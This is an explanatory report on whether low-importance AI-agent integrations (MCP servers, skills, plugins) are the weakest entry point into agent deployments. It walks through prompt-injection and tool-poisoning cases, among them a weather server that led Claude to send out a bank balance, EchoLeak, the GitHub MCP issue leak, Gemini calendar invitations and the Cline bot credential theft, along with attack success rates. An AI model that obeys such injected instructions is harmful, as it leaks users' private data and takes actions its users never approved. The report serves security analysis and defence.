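# Low-importance integrations as an entry point into AI agent deployments

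## What an AI agent's integrations are, and the claim made about them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. An agent asked about tomorrow's meeting can find it in a calendar, move it, and email the attendees, while a plain chatbot can only reply in words. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives much the same description in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*.

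An agent's tools usually come from integrations, which are outside components that someone has attached to it. Some integrations, such as a link to the customer database, matter a great deal to their owner. Many others are *peripheral*, meaning that their failure would do their owner little harm. For example, a weather lookup, a website chat widget or a helper that formats the weekly update could be down for a month and only cause annoyance. The claim at issue is that peripheral integrations are the weakest point of entry to the valuable systems attached to the same agent or organisation.

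### How an agent uses a tool

A language model only produces text. As Anthropic writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." When a user asks an agent about the weather in Paris, an example from OpenAI's *Function calling*, the model outputs a request for the weather, and an ordinary program, the application, looks it up.

Before the model answers, the application gives it a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the inputs it accepts (here, a location). The entry doesn't include the tool's code, so this description is the model's only information about the tool. With OpenAI's models, the entries go into the system message, the text that comes before the user's message, so they take up part of the model's context (all the text available to it when it writes). OpenAI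 suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 tools, and its newer models can search for rarely used ones and load them later.

The model receives the question and the list of tools, and either answers or writes a tool call, a short structured message that names the weather tool and gives "Paris" as the location. The application extracts the location and runs the operation, which for a weather tool is a request to a forecasting service and for another tool might be a database query or a change to a file. The application then adds the result, 25 degrees, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model: the tool definitions, the question, the call and the result. The model either answers that it is 25 degrees in Paris or calls another tool, and the cycle repeats until it makes no more calls.

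Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers for a few tools, including web search, so the model may search several times before the customer's application receives a response.

Whoever supplies a tool can put text into the model's context through both the tool's description and its results. That context also holds the user's request and the output of every other tool in the conversation. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats the description as trusted context, even though a stranger may have written it.

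### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. It lets a developer write a tool once and expect it to work with many agents. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,121 MCP servers that together offer 90,200 tools.

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the protocol. The application a person uses, such as the Claude desktop app or the code editor Visual Studio Code, is the *host*. The host creates a separate *client* for each server to maintain the connection to it. MCP's *Architecture overview* describes how a tool call passes through these parts. Each client requests a list of tools from its server, and the host combines the lists into one registry from which the model can choose. When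 the model chooses a tool, the host identifies the server that provides it, passes on the call, and adds the reply to the conversation. A server can later add or change tools and notify any client that has requested such notifications. The host then updates the tools available to the model, even in the middle of a conversation.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the current specification, includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Each server receives only the information it needs, while the host keeps the full conversation history and controls anything that passes between servers. A weather server therefore has no direct connection to a server that handles files.

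They do share a host, though, and the host may pass one's output to a model that can call the other. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) state that it covers the exchange of context and does not dictate how an application uses its model or manages the context it collects. According to Zha and colleagues, MCP also leaves most security enforcement to the individual servers, including authentication and the boundaries between one tool's privileges and another's.

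### Connectors, skills and plugins, and where they run

Vendors have their own names for what they let customers attach, and the names overlap.

A *connector* lets an agent look things up and take actions in an outside service, such as a calendar or an issue tracker. Anthropic uses this term, while OpenAI mostly calls the same thing an app. Many connectors are MCP servers with a sign-in page.

A *skill* is a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Anthropic launched the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December (*Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, 2025). The model's context includes the name and description of every installed skill from the start. The agent loads the full instructions only when a task needs them, and it can then run any scripts in the skill's folder. Some skills, such as a page of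 instructions for laying out a weekly update, have no scripts and don't connect to anything.

In both companies' current products, a *plugin* is a bundle. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes packages that combine skills with one or more apps. A plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also include MCP server settings and scripts that run automatically at set moments, such as before or after each tool call. One click on "install" may therefore add several integrations. When a user uninstalls a plugin from Codex, the bundled apps stay installed until the user removes them separately in ChatGPT.

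Integrations run in different places, which affects what they can access. Some run on the user's own machine. The Agentic AI Foundation recalls that MCP's designers first had in mind a single AI application talking to a server process on the same computer. Anthropic still offers local connectors, called desktop extensions. It recommends them in *When to use desktop and web connectors* for tools that need operating system access, for example to the filesystem, the clipboard or other running programs.

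Most connectors, however, are remote. Often the company that already holds the data runs the server. Sentry, which tracks software errors, hosts its own MCP server, so a customer who connects to it is dealing with a company that already has the error reports. A remote server can also belong to the customer, or to a third party that previously held none of the customer's data. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) advises organisations to treat anything they send to a custom MCP server as shared externally.

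The AI vendor hosts the remaining integrations. Anthropic, for example, hosts web search and runs the skills in its Claude apps inside a code sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. A skill that someone installs in an agent on their own laptop may run without a sandbox.

### Access tokens and scopes

A calendar connector usually gets access to a user's calendar through OAuth, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules. A cruder method would be for the user to share their password, which opens everything in the account and keeps working until the user changes it.

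The IETF's draft *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to print a few photos stored on a photo-sharing site. Instead of giving the printing service a password, the user tells the photo site to grant it access. The site then issues an access token, a credential that lets one service act on another in a user's name without the password. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which is the list of actions it permits. A narrow scope might let the printing service only view photos. With a broad scope, it could also delete them, although this extra permission wouldn't affect the prints.

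Many such tokens are *bearer* credentials, meaning that the site accepts them from anyone. A thief who copies the printer's token can do whatever its scope allows until the token expires or someone cancels it.

Agents use the same arrangement. To connect an app to ChatGPT, a user signs in to the outside service, then reviews and approves the scopes, such as read access to files or a calendar. ChatGPT receives a token but not the password. OpenAI also stores a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it uses to obtain short-lived access tokens. It keeps all of these out of the model's context, which makes it harder for an attacker to get the model to reveal one. The model can still request any action that the token permits.

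An integration's permissions also tend to remain in place after people stop using it. For example, if a user switches a Claude connector off in a conversation, Anthropic keeps Claude signed in to the service until the user disconnects it.

### Four terms from security

*Prompt injection* is text from an outsider that a model treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives its instructions and its data in one stream, with no clear line between them. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, an unknown sender emails the user a message containing hidden instructions. When the user's email agent reads it, the agent gathers sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker, who never logs in to anything. An attacker can also plant such text in a web page, a document or a tool's output. Planting it in a tool's own description is called tool poisoning.

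*Lateral movement* means going from the first compromised system to others connected to it. An intruder who gets into a receptionist's computer probably wants access to the systems it can log in to, not the visitor log. In an AI agent deployment, the connections an intruder could follow include stored tokens, shared files and the model's ability to call other tools.

A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software or a service they chose to trust. The attacker tampers with a supplier's product, or supplies a malicious one from the start, and the victims install it themselves, perhaps as a routine update. A compromised tool in an AI agent can run hostile code, as any compromised program can. It can also carry a prompt injection, because its output goes straight into the model's context.

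*Least privilege* is the rule that each component gets only the access its task requires. A weather tool needs a place name and a connection to a forecasting service, but not access to the filesystem. The rule limits what an intruder can access after a break-in, but does nothing to prevent one. It also makes the agent somewhat less convenient, because an agent with fewer permissions can do less on its own.

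### The argument

Two properties of an integration are easy to run together. Its *importance* is what the owner loses if it stops working. Its *reach* is everything that someone in control of it could read or do through it. The weather lookup has almost no importance, and that alone tells the owner nothing about its reach. The claim depends on the gap between the two, and it comes apart into four premises:

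1. Organisations and users check peripheral integrations less carefully than the systems beside them.
2. Attaching a peripheral integration gives whoever controls it reach far beyond its purpose.
3. Outsiders can in practice gain that control, or feed text through the integration without it.
4. This is easier than the other ways in.

Therefore peripheral integrations are the weakest entry point.

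The premise about reach concerns permissions and design. It could be true of a weather tool that runs on a laptop with access to every file, and false of one that runs in a sandbox with access to none. The premise about outsiders covers two situations. In the first, the attacker controls the integration, having written it, hijacked it or broken into the company that runs it. In the second, the integration is legitimate and works as intended, but it fetches something a stranger wrote, such as a support ticket, and the model reads it. Checking the integration's code may not help in the second case, because the code may have no flaw.

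The comparison in premise 4 covers more alternatives than it may seem. Attackers can also trick employees into revealing their passwords, exploit a server that nobody has updated, or go through *important* integrations. An email connector, for example, is important to most offices and delivers text from strangers all day. So evidence that attackers get in through integrations in general is not yet evidence that they get in through the minor ones.

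Premises 2 and 3 are enough to support a more modest conclusion, that peripheral integrations are a real way into an agent deployment. If outsiders can take control of a minor tool, or pass text through it, and the tool can reach valuable systems, then those systems are exposed. This is true even if another route is easier.

Premise 4 supplies the comparison that the word "weakest" requires. Premise 1 gives a reason to expect premise 4 to be true but doesn't establish it, since an integration that nobody checks may still be harder to exploit than a guarded one for which the attacker has a password. An organisation that found stolen passwords to be the easier route would have to give up the strong claim, but a weather tool would still be a security concern.

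## Why an unimportant integration can reach important systems

Wherever a weather lookup is installed, its owner loses only a forecast when it breaks. What an intruder can reach through it depends on what else the agent can access. The lookup gives an intruder almost nothing to steal in a public chatbot with no other tools or private data, but it may give them a way into the owner's bank account if the assistant can also open that account.

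Important integrations vary just as much in what they let an intruder do. An office that loses its email connector loses a day's work, and someone who controls the connector may be able to read every message and write to every client. An online shop also loses sales for every hour that its sales assistant can't search the public catalogue. But if that search is the assistant's only tool, an intruder who took it over could show shoppers false prices but would find only prices already on the website, with no customer records to read and no other tool to call.

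In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol's blog, the protocol's maintainers argue that the risk of an email search tool depends on the agent's other tools. They call risk "a property of the session, not of any single server." Users therefore can't easily judge an integration's reach when installing it. If a user approves a weather lookup in January and connects a bank account to the same agent in June, the lookup's reach grows even though nobody has changed it.

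An integration can reach further than its purpose requires through the text it adds to a shared context, through stored access tokens, and through code that runs on the user's machine.

### Text in a shared context

Although MCP keeps servers apart, a weather server that can't open anyone's mail can still put words in front of a model that can.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls one form of this "tool shadowing". Text from a malicious server stays in the model's context and changes how the model later uses another server's tools, for instance by making it add a recipient to an email. The malicious server never calls the mail tool, so a record of its activity would probably look normal. In *MCP* (2025), a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger warns that adding a hostile server to a conversation is enough to hijack the conversation, even if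 the model calls none of the server's tools.

Some applications now load fewer tools at once. According to Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access*, Claude by default chooses which connectors to load based on what the user is working on. That should keep a rarely used connector's text out of most conversations, but a weather tool will still load when a user asks about the weather.

An attacker who relies on text needs the model to comply, and the model may ignore the text or refuse. The other two channels don't require its compliance.

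### Stored access tokens

A weather lookup usually needs no account, but many other minor integrations do, such as a helper that collects material for the weekly update from an employee's files. Anthropic explains in its guide to connectors that Claude inherits each person's permissions in the connected service, and that a custom connector with a shared credential can reach anything that credential gives access to. The update helper may therefore be able to open every file the employee can, unless someone chose a narrower scope.

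Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can restrict a connector for the whole organisation, for example by letting Claude search email but not send it. This restriction applies only to Claude's own calls, so it wouldn't stop a thief who copied the connector's token and used it to access the mail service directly. The model's judgement wouldn't help either, because the thief's requests wouldn't go through the model.

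### Code on the user's machine

A local integration is a program that, unless confined, can usually open any file its user can, without going through the model. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious server and waits for people to install it as instructed. The attacker's goals may include taking over the machine that runs the server, manipulating the model, or deceiving the user. The attacker can do all of this without breaking the rules of MCP.

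Such a program can also keep running after its owner has stopped using it. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where defences against MCP attacks belong, describes a common "configure once, run always" model, in which the application restarts every registered server at each startup without asking the user again. A formatting helper that someone tried once may still be running months later.

In at least one Claude product, Anthropic runs local connectors in a sandbox that limits network access and gives each connector a separate folder to write in. This considerably reduces what a hostile connector's code can do, but the connector's text still goes to the model.

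### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew about a version of the shared-context problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can execute. To let the compiler record statistics about its use, the staff had given it permission to write files in a directory that also held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

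The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy explained that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one applied. He couldn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output, because it had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, a harmless weather lookup becomes a risk when someone connects the same agent to a bank.

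An AI agent fits most of this description. It has its user's permission to read email or check an account, but it also receives text from parties without that permission and may act for those parties. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's idea to agents and predicts that they will multiply such deputies "at superhuman rates."

Hardy's compiler is an imperfect analogy for an agent, though. Hardy's customer was entitled to give the compiler a file name, but a weather server's forecast is supposed to be information and shouldn't direct the agent at all. The compiler also carried out every request, while a model can detect that a request makes no sense and decline it.

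Hardy's remedy also works poorly for AI agents. He proposed *capabilities*, references that identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for one of their own files, and the compiler would write the debugging output there. Knowing the billing file's name would no longer be enough to make the compiler write to it. This works because a programmer can tell which part of the compiler writes statistics and which part writes debugging output. A language model has no such clearly separated parts, and an ordinary tool call doesn't record whether the user's request or a server's text prompted it.

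*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates the confused deputy problem to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted actions. This standard is awkward for agents, because people use an agent so that what it reads will influence what it does.

The confused deputy problem explains only attacks that work through text the agent reads. An attacker with a stolen token, or with code already running on the laptop, can use the access directly without tricking the agent.

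### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped to coin the term "prompt injection", lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow an instruction in a stranger's text, read private data and send it to the stranger. If the agent lacks any one of them, this attack fails.

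A single integration can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which can read public issues that anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish proposed code changes. In other cases the three come from separate systems. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager whose agent has access to two issue trackers, email, customer support and a data warehouse. A stranger can write to customer support but can't open the warehouse. The agent can read both, and it can send email.

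A peripheral integration seldom holds much private data, but it may well bring in outside text, and almost any tool that contacts the internet can carry data out. Willison points out that loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, may be enough. A weather lookup, for example, normally contacts an outside forecasting service each time it runs. This matters little if the service is trustworthy, but an attacker who controls the lookup can supply two of the three parts, the outside text and the way to send data out. The agent's other integrations then only have to supply the private data.

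Another tool sometimes matters more to an attack than the minor integration does. MCP's maintainers describe an attack in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that ran code on the user's computer. They consider the code tool the critical part, because a single injected instruction can cause a leak when an agent has unrestricted access to the command line, whether that tool came through MCP or was built into the application. In their view, MCP's contribution is to make such a chain easy to assemble.

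The trifecta tests only for data theft. It misses an agent that deletes files on a stranger's instruction, because that agent does damage without sending anything out.

### A weather server and a bank balance

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) built the whole trifecta around a weather server. They added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example server in the MCP documentation. They then ran it in the Claude Desktop app beside a separate banking server with access to one author's account at Monzo, a British bank.

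The modified weather server still provided forecasts. It also supplied text describing the user's bank balance as useful for personalised weather advice, and a tool that sent data to an outside address. When the author asked for a forecast, Claude read the balance through the banking server, then used the weather server's tool to send it to that address, along with the author's location and the time. The two servers never communicated directly, and the attack didn't require a stolen password or a flaw in the bank's software.

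The setup took less than two hours and cost nothing. Croce and South report one successful demonstration and give no success rate.

The author started the attack by calling a *prompt template*, a ready-made request that an MCP server can offer to users. In effect, the user asked Claude to follow the weather server's text. A model would probably follow such a request more readily than an instruction inside a forecast, so the demonstration is weaker evidence about attacks through a tool's results.

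Claude Desktop also asked for approval before each tool call, including the one that sent the balance out. Croce and South assumed that a user would agree, since each request looked like part of the personalised advice. They didn't test this, because their only user was an author who knew what was happening. The assumption is plausible, though. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coding study in which only 143 of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

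Croce and South list several limits on their attack. The victim must already have connected something valuable, and the bank's authorisation must still be valid, which Monzo required renewing after 30 hours. A careful user might wonder why a weather service needs to send data anywhere. The free address that received the data would expire after a week without use. They conclude that the practical danger is confined to targeted attacks on people who have valuable integrations and limited security awareness.

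### What one staged case proves about premise 2

A single successful attack on ordinary software in its default configuration is enough to show that, as premise 2 states, a peripheral integration can reach far beyond its purpose. It doesn't show how often a model would comply, or how many people have connected a minor tool and a valuable one to the same agent.

The same path from an unimportant integration to an important one exists in any application that shows one model the text of several integrations and lets it call all their tools. Croce and South overstate this when they write that installing any MCP server gives it access to all the other servers' data through the AI assistant. Their weather server couldn't query the bank itself, and its text could only instruct the model to do so. It got the balance because a banking server was also installed, the model complied, and the user approved.

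Premise 2 therefore needs a condition. A peripheral integration can reach far beyond its purpose if it has a broad token or runs unconfined on a machine with valuable files, or if it shares a model with valuable tools and that model can be manipulated into using them. Many installations could meet this condition.

The demonstration provides almost no evidence about premise 3, that outsiders can in practice gain control of an integration. Croce and South wrote the malicious server and installed it themselves, while a real attacker would have to either persuade someone else to install it or take over a server already in use.

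The need for a bank connection is now less of an obstacle. In 2025 the author used a simple example server to connect the account. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, on November 5, 2026 the company began offering some paying customers in the United States a test version of Personal Finance, which links bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. ChatGPT has a similar feature. An expert told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that the financial information ChatGPT's feature collects can reveal intimate details of a person's life, even if the feature can't see full account numbers or change the accounts.

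### Whether current applications still behave this way

An unimportant integration can still reach an important one through the model, because Claude can use connectors for different services in one conversation and can bring in a connected app without the user naming it. No one appears to have published a repeat of the weather demonstration on a current application, so the evidence on whether it would still work is indirect.

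In October 2026 Anthropic announced that *auto mode* would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Some approval requests remain. In at least one Claude product, for example, Claude asks by default before it uses a tool from a custom connector. For work that involves money, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider returning to manual approval.

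Recent models also seem much harder to trick. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test coding agents in July 2026 with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode's extra safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so much of the resistance seems to come from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% of the attacks succeeded with a comparable automatic review, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no review.

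If these results apply to the weather trick, it would probably fail against a current Claude model most of the time. They may not fully apply, because Trajectory Labs tested coding agents that encountered hostile content through a browser tool, while Croce and South's user had installed the hostile server and chosen to run its template. Willison accepted in August 2026 that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. Anthropic states in Claude Code's documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety."

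Protection also varies between applications. OpenAI offers an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. An application from a smaller developer may use an older model and have no automated check. Croce and South point out that MCP recommends asking the user for approval but doesn't enforce it.

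## Instructions hidden in what tools return

Croce and South had to write and install a malicious weather server to get at the bank balance. Many attacks through text don't need one, because an outsider can put instructions somewhere a legitimate tool reads, such as an inbox or a web page, and the tool passes them to the model.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Databases do have such a boundary. A program can send a database a command with a blank in it, then send a customer's name separately to fill the blank. If the customer typed something that looks like a command, the database still stores it as a name, because it doesn't run text sent to fill a blank.

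A language model receives instructions and data in a single stream. Markers in the stream show where each part came from, and developers train their models to give a tool's output less authority than the user's request. That training produces a strong tendency, but no separate mechanism stops an instruction hidden in a weather tool's forecast from affecting the next tool call.

Warning the model doesn't create a security boundary either, because the warning is just more input text, and the model may not follow it. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tested three models from 2024 with an instruction never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. Attacks that went from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time without the warning and 47.2% with it. Newer models resist these attacks far better, but mostly because of their training.

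Developers also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in a tool's output, because users sometimes want the agent to follow those instructions. A user may ask an agent to follow the setup guide in a project folder, or to do what their manager's latest email asks. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the model often has to guess at both.

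### Three sources of hostile text

Hostile text can come from a tool's description, from the results of a malicious tool, or from a legitimate tool that returns text written by an outsider.

An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's description. This is called tool poisoning, and the security company Invariant Labs brought it to wide attention in April 2025. The attacker has to control the integration, or at least its description, but doesn't need the model to call the tool. A reviewer or an automated scanner can read the description before anyone installs the tool, but a server can change its descriptions later, so an early review may not be enough.

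An attacker who controls an integration can also hide instructions in a tool's results, and the tool's description may be harmless. The server composes each result when the model calls the tool, so it could return ordinary forecasts to a reviewer for weeks and one containing hostile instructions to a chosen user. If the server is remote, the reviewer can't inspect its code either.

A tool with no malicious code can still pass an attacker's instructions to the agent when it fetches an email, support ticket or product review that contains them. The attacker needs no access to the integration, so reviewing its code doesn't prevent the attack.

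When a tool isn't itself malicious, its exposure to hidden instructions depends on who can write to the sources it reads, which has little to do with the tool's importance. This complicates the claim that peripheral integrations are the weakest entry point. A weather lookup that fetches temperatures from a national forecasting service gives outsiders almost no way to insert text. An email connector is far more important and usually also far more exposed. A minor tool can be just as exposed if it reads text that outsiders write, such as a helper that collects customer reviews for the weekly update.

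### ChatGPT plugins in 2023

The earliest well-known case does fit the claim. OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Each was a single integration, unlike the bundles now called plugins. In May 2023 Johann Rehberger tried WebPilot, which read web pages, together with Zapier, which connected ChatGPT to the user's other accounts, including email.

In a demonstration, the researcher Rehberger put instructions on a web page and asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. ChatGPT instead fetched an email through Zapier, then used WebPilot to send a summary of it to his server. The inbox was the valuable part, but the instructions came in and the summary went out through WebPilot, a page reader that anyone could have done without. Zapier responded by making its plugin ask the user for confirmation.

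In June 2023 Rehberger showed that a web page could also be used to misuse a plugin with access to a user's GitHub account, for instance to make private code repositories public. OpenAI removed that plugin from its store, then shut down the whole plugin system in April 2024. Both findings therefore concern a discontinued system, but people still connect web page readers and email accounts to the same agent.

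### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, documents and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. If they later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot would retrieve it along with internal material, and the instructions could make Copilot put confidential information in the address of an image. The employee's browser would then load the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

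The researchers' email got past Copilot's existing filter for prompt injection. It could potentially have exposed anything the employee's Copilot could retrieve.

EchoLeak was also a demonstration. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers before publication, and reported that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak offers little support for the claim about peripheral integrations, because the text arrived through email, which is one of an office's most important systems, and access to email is a core part of Copilot.

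### GitHub's MCP server

A month earlier, in May 2025, Invariant Labs published a finding about GitHub's MCP server that Willison later used as an example of the lethal trifecta. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers filed an issue containing instructions, then asked Claude, in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the repository's open issues.

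Claude read the issue, opened the same user's private repositories, and put what it found, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, into a proposed change to the public repository. The researchers had created the accounts for the test, so it exposed no real person's data.

GitHub couldn't fix this by correcting a bug, because each tool had worked as designed. Invariant Labs recommended restricting an agent to one repository per session and monitoring what passes between tools. GitHub later added an optional *lockdown mode*, which withholds public-repository content written by people without permission to change the code. This reduces the number of people whose text can reach the agent, but it also hides many genuine bug reports from it.

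The user's permissions mattered as much as the hostile issue. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the same issue could have caused some mischief there but couldn't have exposed the salary.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Strangers can also write to a person's calendar. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair put instructions in Google Calendar invitations and sent them to accounts that used Gemini, Google's assistant. Gemini read the invitations when the user asked about upcoming events.

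The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios against Gemini's web and mobile versions and Google Assistant. In some, Gemini deleted calendar events or revealed the subjects of emails. In others, it opened the shutters in a flat, switched on a boiler or started a video call. These worked because the same assistant could control the user's smart home and open apps on their phone, so instructions hidden in calendar data could affect those too, just as instructions hidden in a weather lookup's results could affect a bank account the assistant can access.

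The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They reported them to Google in February 2025, six months before publication, and Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions. With these defences in place, the researchers rated the remaining risk between very low and medium.

### The Cline incident

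Cline is an open-source coding agent. In December 2025 its developers added a bot to the project's GitHub page to sort incoming issues. The bot was itself an AI agent, and it read the title of every issue that anyone filed. It was peripheral to the project. If it had stopped working, the developers would have gone back to sorting issues by hand.

Security researcher Adnan Khan found that a hostile title could make the bot run commands on the machine that hosted its job. The job didn't hold the credentials for publishing Cline's software, but it shared stored build files with another job that did, and an attacker could tamper with those files to get into the second job. Khan reported this privately on January 1, 2026, received no answer, and published it on February 9. Cline's developers removed the bot within an hour.

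Cline's developers also tried to replace the exposed credentials, but missed one. On February 17 someone used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without asking. About 4,000 people downloaded that version in the eight hours before the developers replaced it. They then cancelled the credential and changed how they publish releases so they no longer need a long-lived one.

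An outsider did real harm in this case, but the damage was small compared with what the same access would have allowed, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Accounts from Khan and from Cline's developers point to the issue-sorting bot as the source of the stolen credential.

This case also gives the strongest support for the claim about peripheral integrations. The bot's owners would hardly have missed it, yet it led to the credential they used to reach every user. However, the bot was itself a small agent, so the case shows a minor addition endangering an organisation, whereas the page reader in ChatGPT endangered other tools attached to the same agent. The text was also only the first step, and a manipulated bot would have been much less useful to an attacker without the shared build files.

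### Seven applications and four kinds of tool poisoning

The cases show that such attacks can work, but not how often. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven applications that can use MCP servers. In November 2025, the researchers connected each application to their own server, whose tool descriptions contained hostile instructions, and typically asked the application to do something harmless, such as add two numbers.

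The four descriptions were written to make the agent read private files and disclose their contents, log everything the user did with other tools, show a link with a disguised destination, and download and run a script. In the table, "partial" means the attack went ahead with warnings or limits.

| Application | Private files | Logging | Disguised link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Blocked | Partial | Blocked | Blocked |
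| Cursor | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Cline | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Continue | Blocked | Blocked | Partial | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code | Partial | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Blocked | Partial |

Huang and colleagues summarise this as a range from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Each percentage is a share of only four verdicts, so a single different outcome would move it by 25 points. The 0% leaves out a partial result. Claude Desktop didn't start the logging tool by itself, but it would have used it if the user had asked.

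Some of the verdicts are weak evidence about the tools' defences. Gemini CLI and Claude Code blocked the disguised link because they run in a text terminal, where the researchers found it couldn't be made. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when explicitly instructed to, which is a weaker test than an instruction the user doesn't know about.

It's also hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the applications. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model, but Cursor, which did worst, ran on an unspecified default selection of models, while most of the others used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also credit the model's own refusals with protecting private files in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. The application does make some difference, because Claude Desktop and Claude Code both used Sonnet 4.5, yet Claude Desktop blocked the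 file attack and Claude Code only partly did.

Five of the seven applications accepted any tool description without examining it, and the other two examined descriptions only in part. Claude Desktop and Cline showed users the details of each tool call before running it, but long entries extended past the edge of the window. A user who didn't scroll sideways could approve a call without seeing that it contained a private file's contents.

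All of this evidence describes software from a year ago, and it doesn't show how many real servers have poisoned descriptions. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasan and colleagues that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers. Some of those descriptions may be badly written rather than malicious, so the share of hostile servers is probably lower.

A poisoned tool also becomes more dangerous when the agent is connected to other servers. Maloyan and Namiot tested 2024 models with one server under an attacker's control and varied how many servers were connected. The attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the hostile server was alone and 78.3% of the time when five servers were connected. Those rates are out of date, but the increase makes sense because each additional server gives the attacker more tools to misuse.

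### How well current models resist

Developers now publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models in its public competitions, where people tried to trick AI agents. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money.

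An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The success rate was 0.0% in the scenarios that involved calling tools, which are the closest match to an agent with a weather lookup. It was highest, at 4.1%, when the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released earlier in the year, had an overall rate of 4.8%. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most had rates between 24% and 53%.

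These were fixed attacks, written before the model existed. Anthropic warns that such tests can give a false sense of security, because a model may do well against known attacks and still fail against new ones. It therefore also reports results against Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks.

The latest and strongest version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic can add *probes*, which inspect each tool result for injected instructions before the model acts on it. With the probes on, the success rate was 12.80%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 36 tasks.

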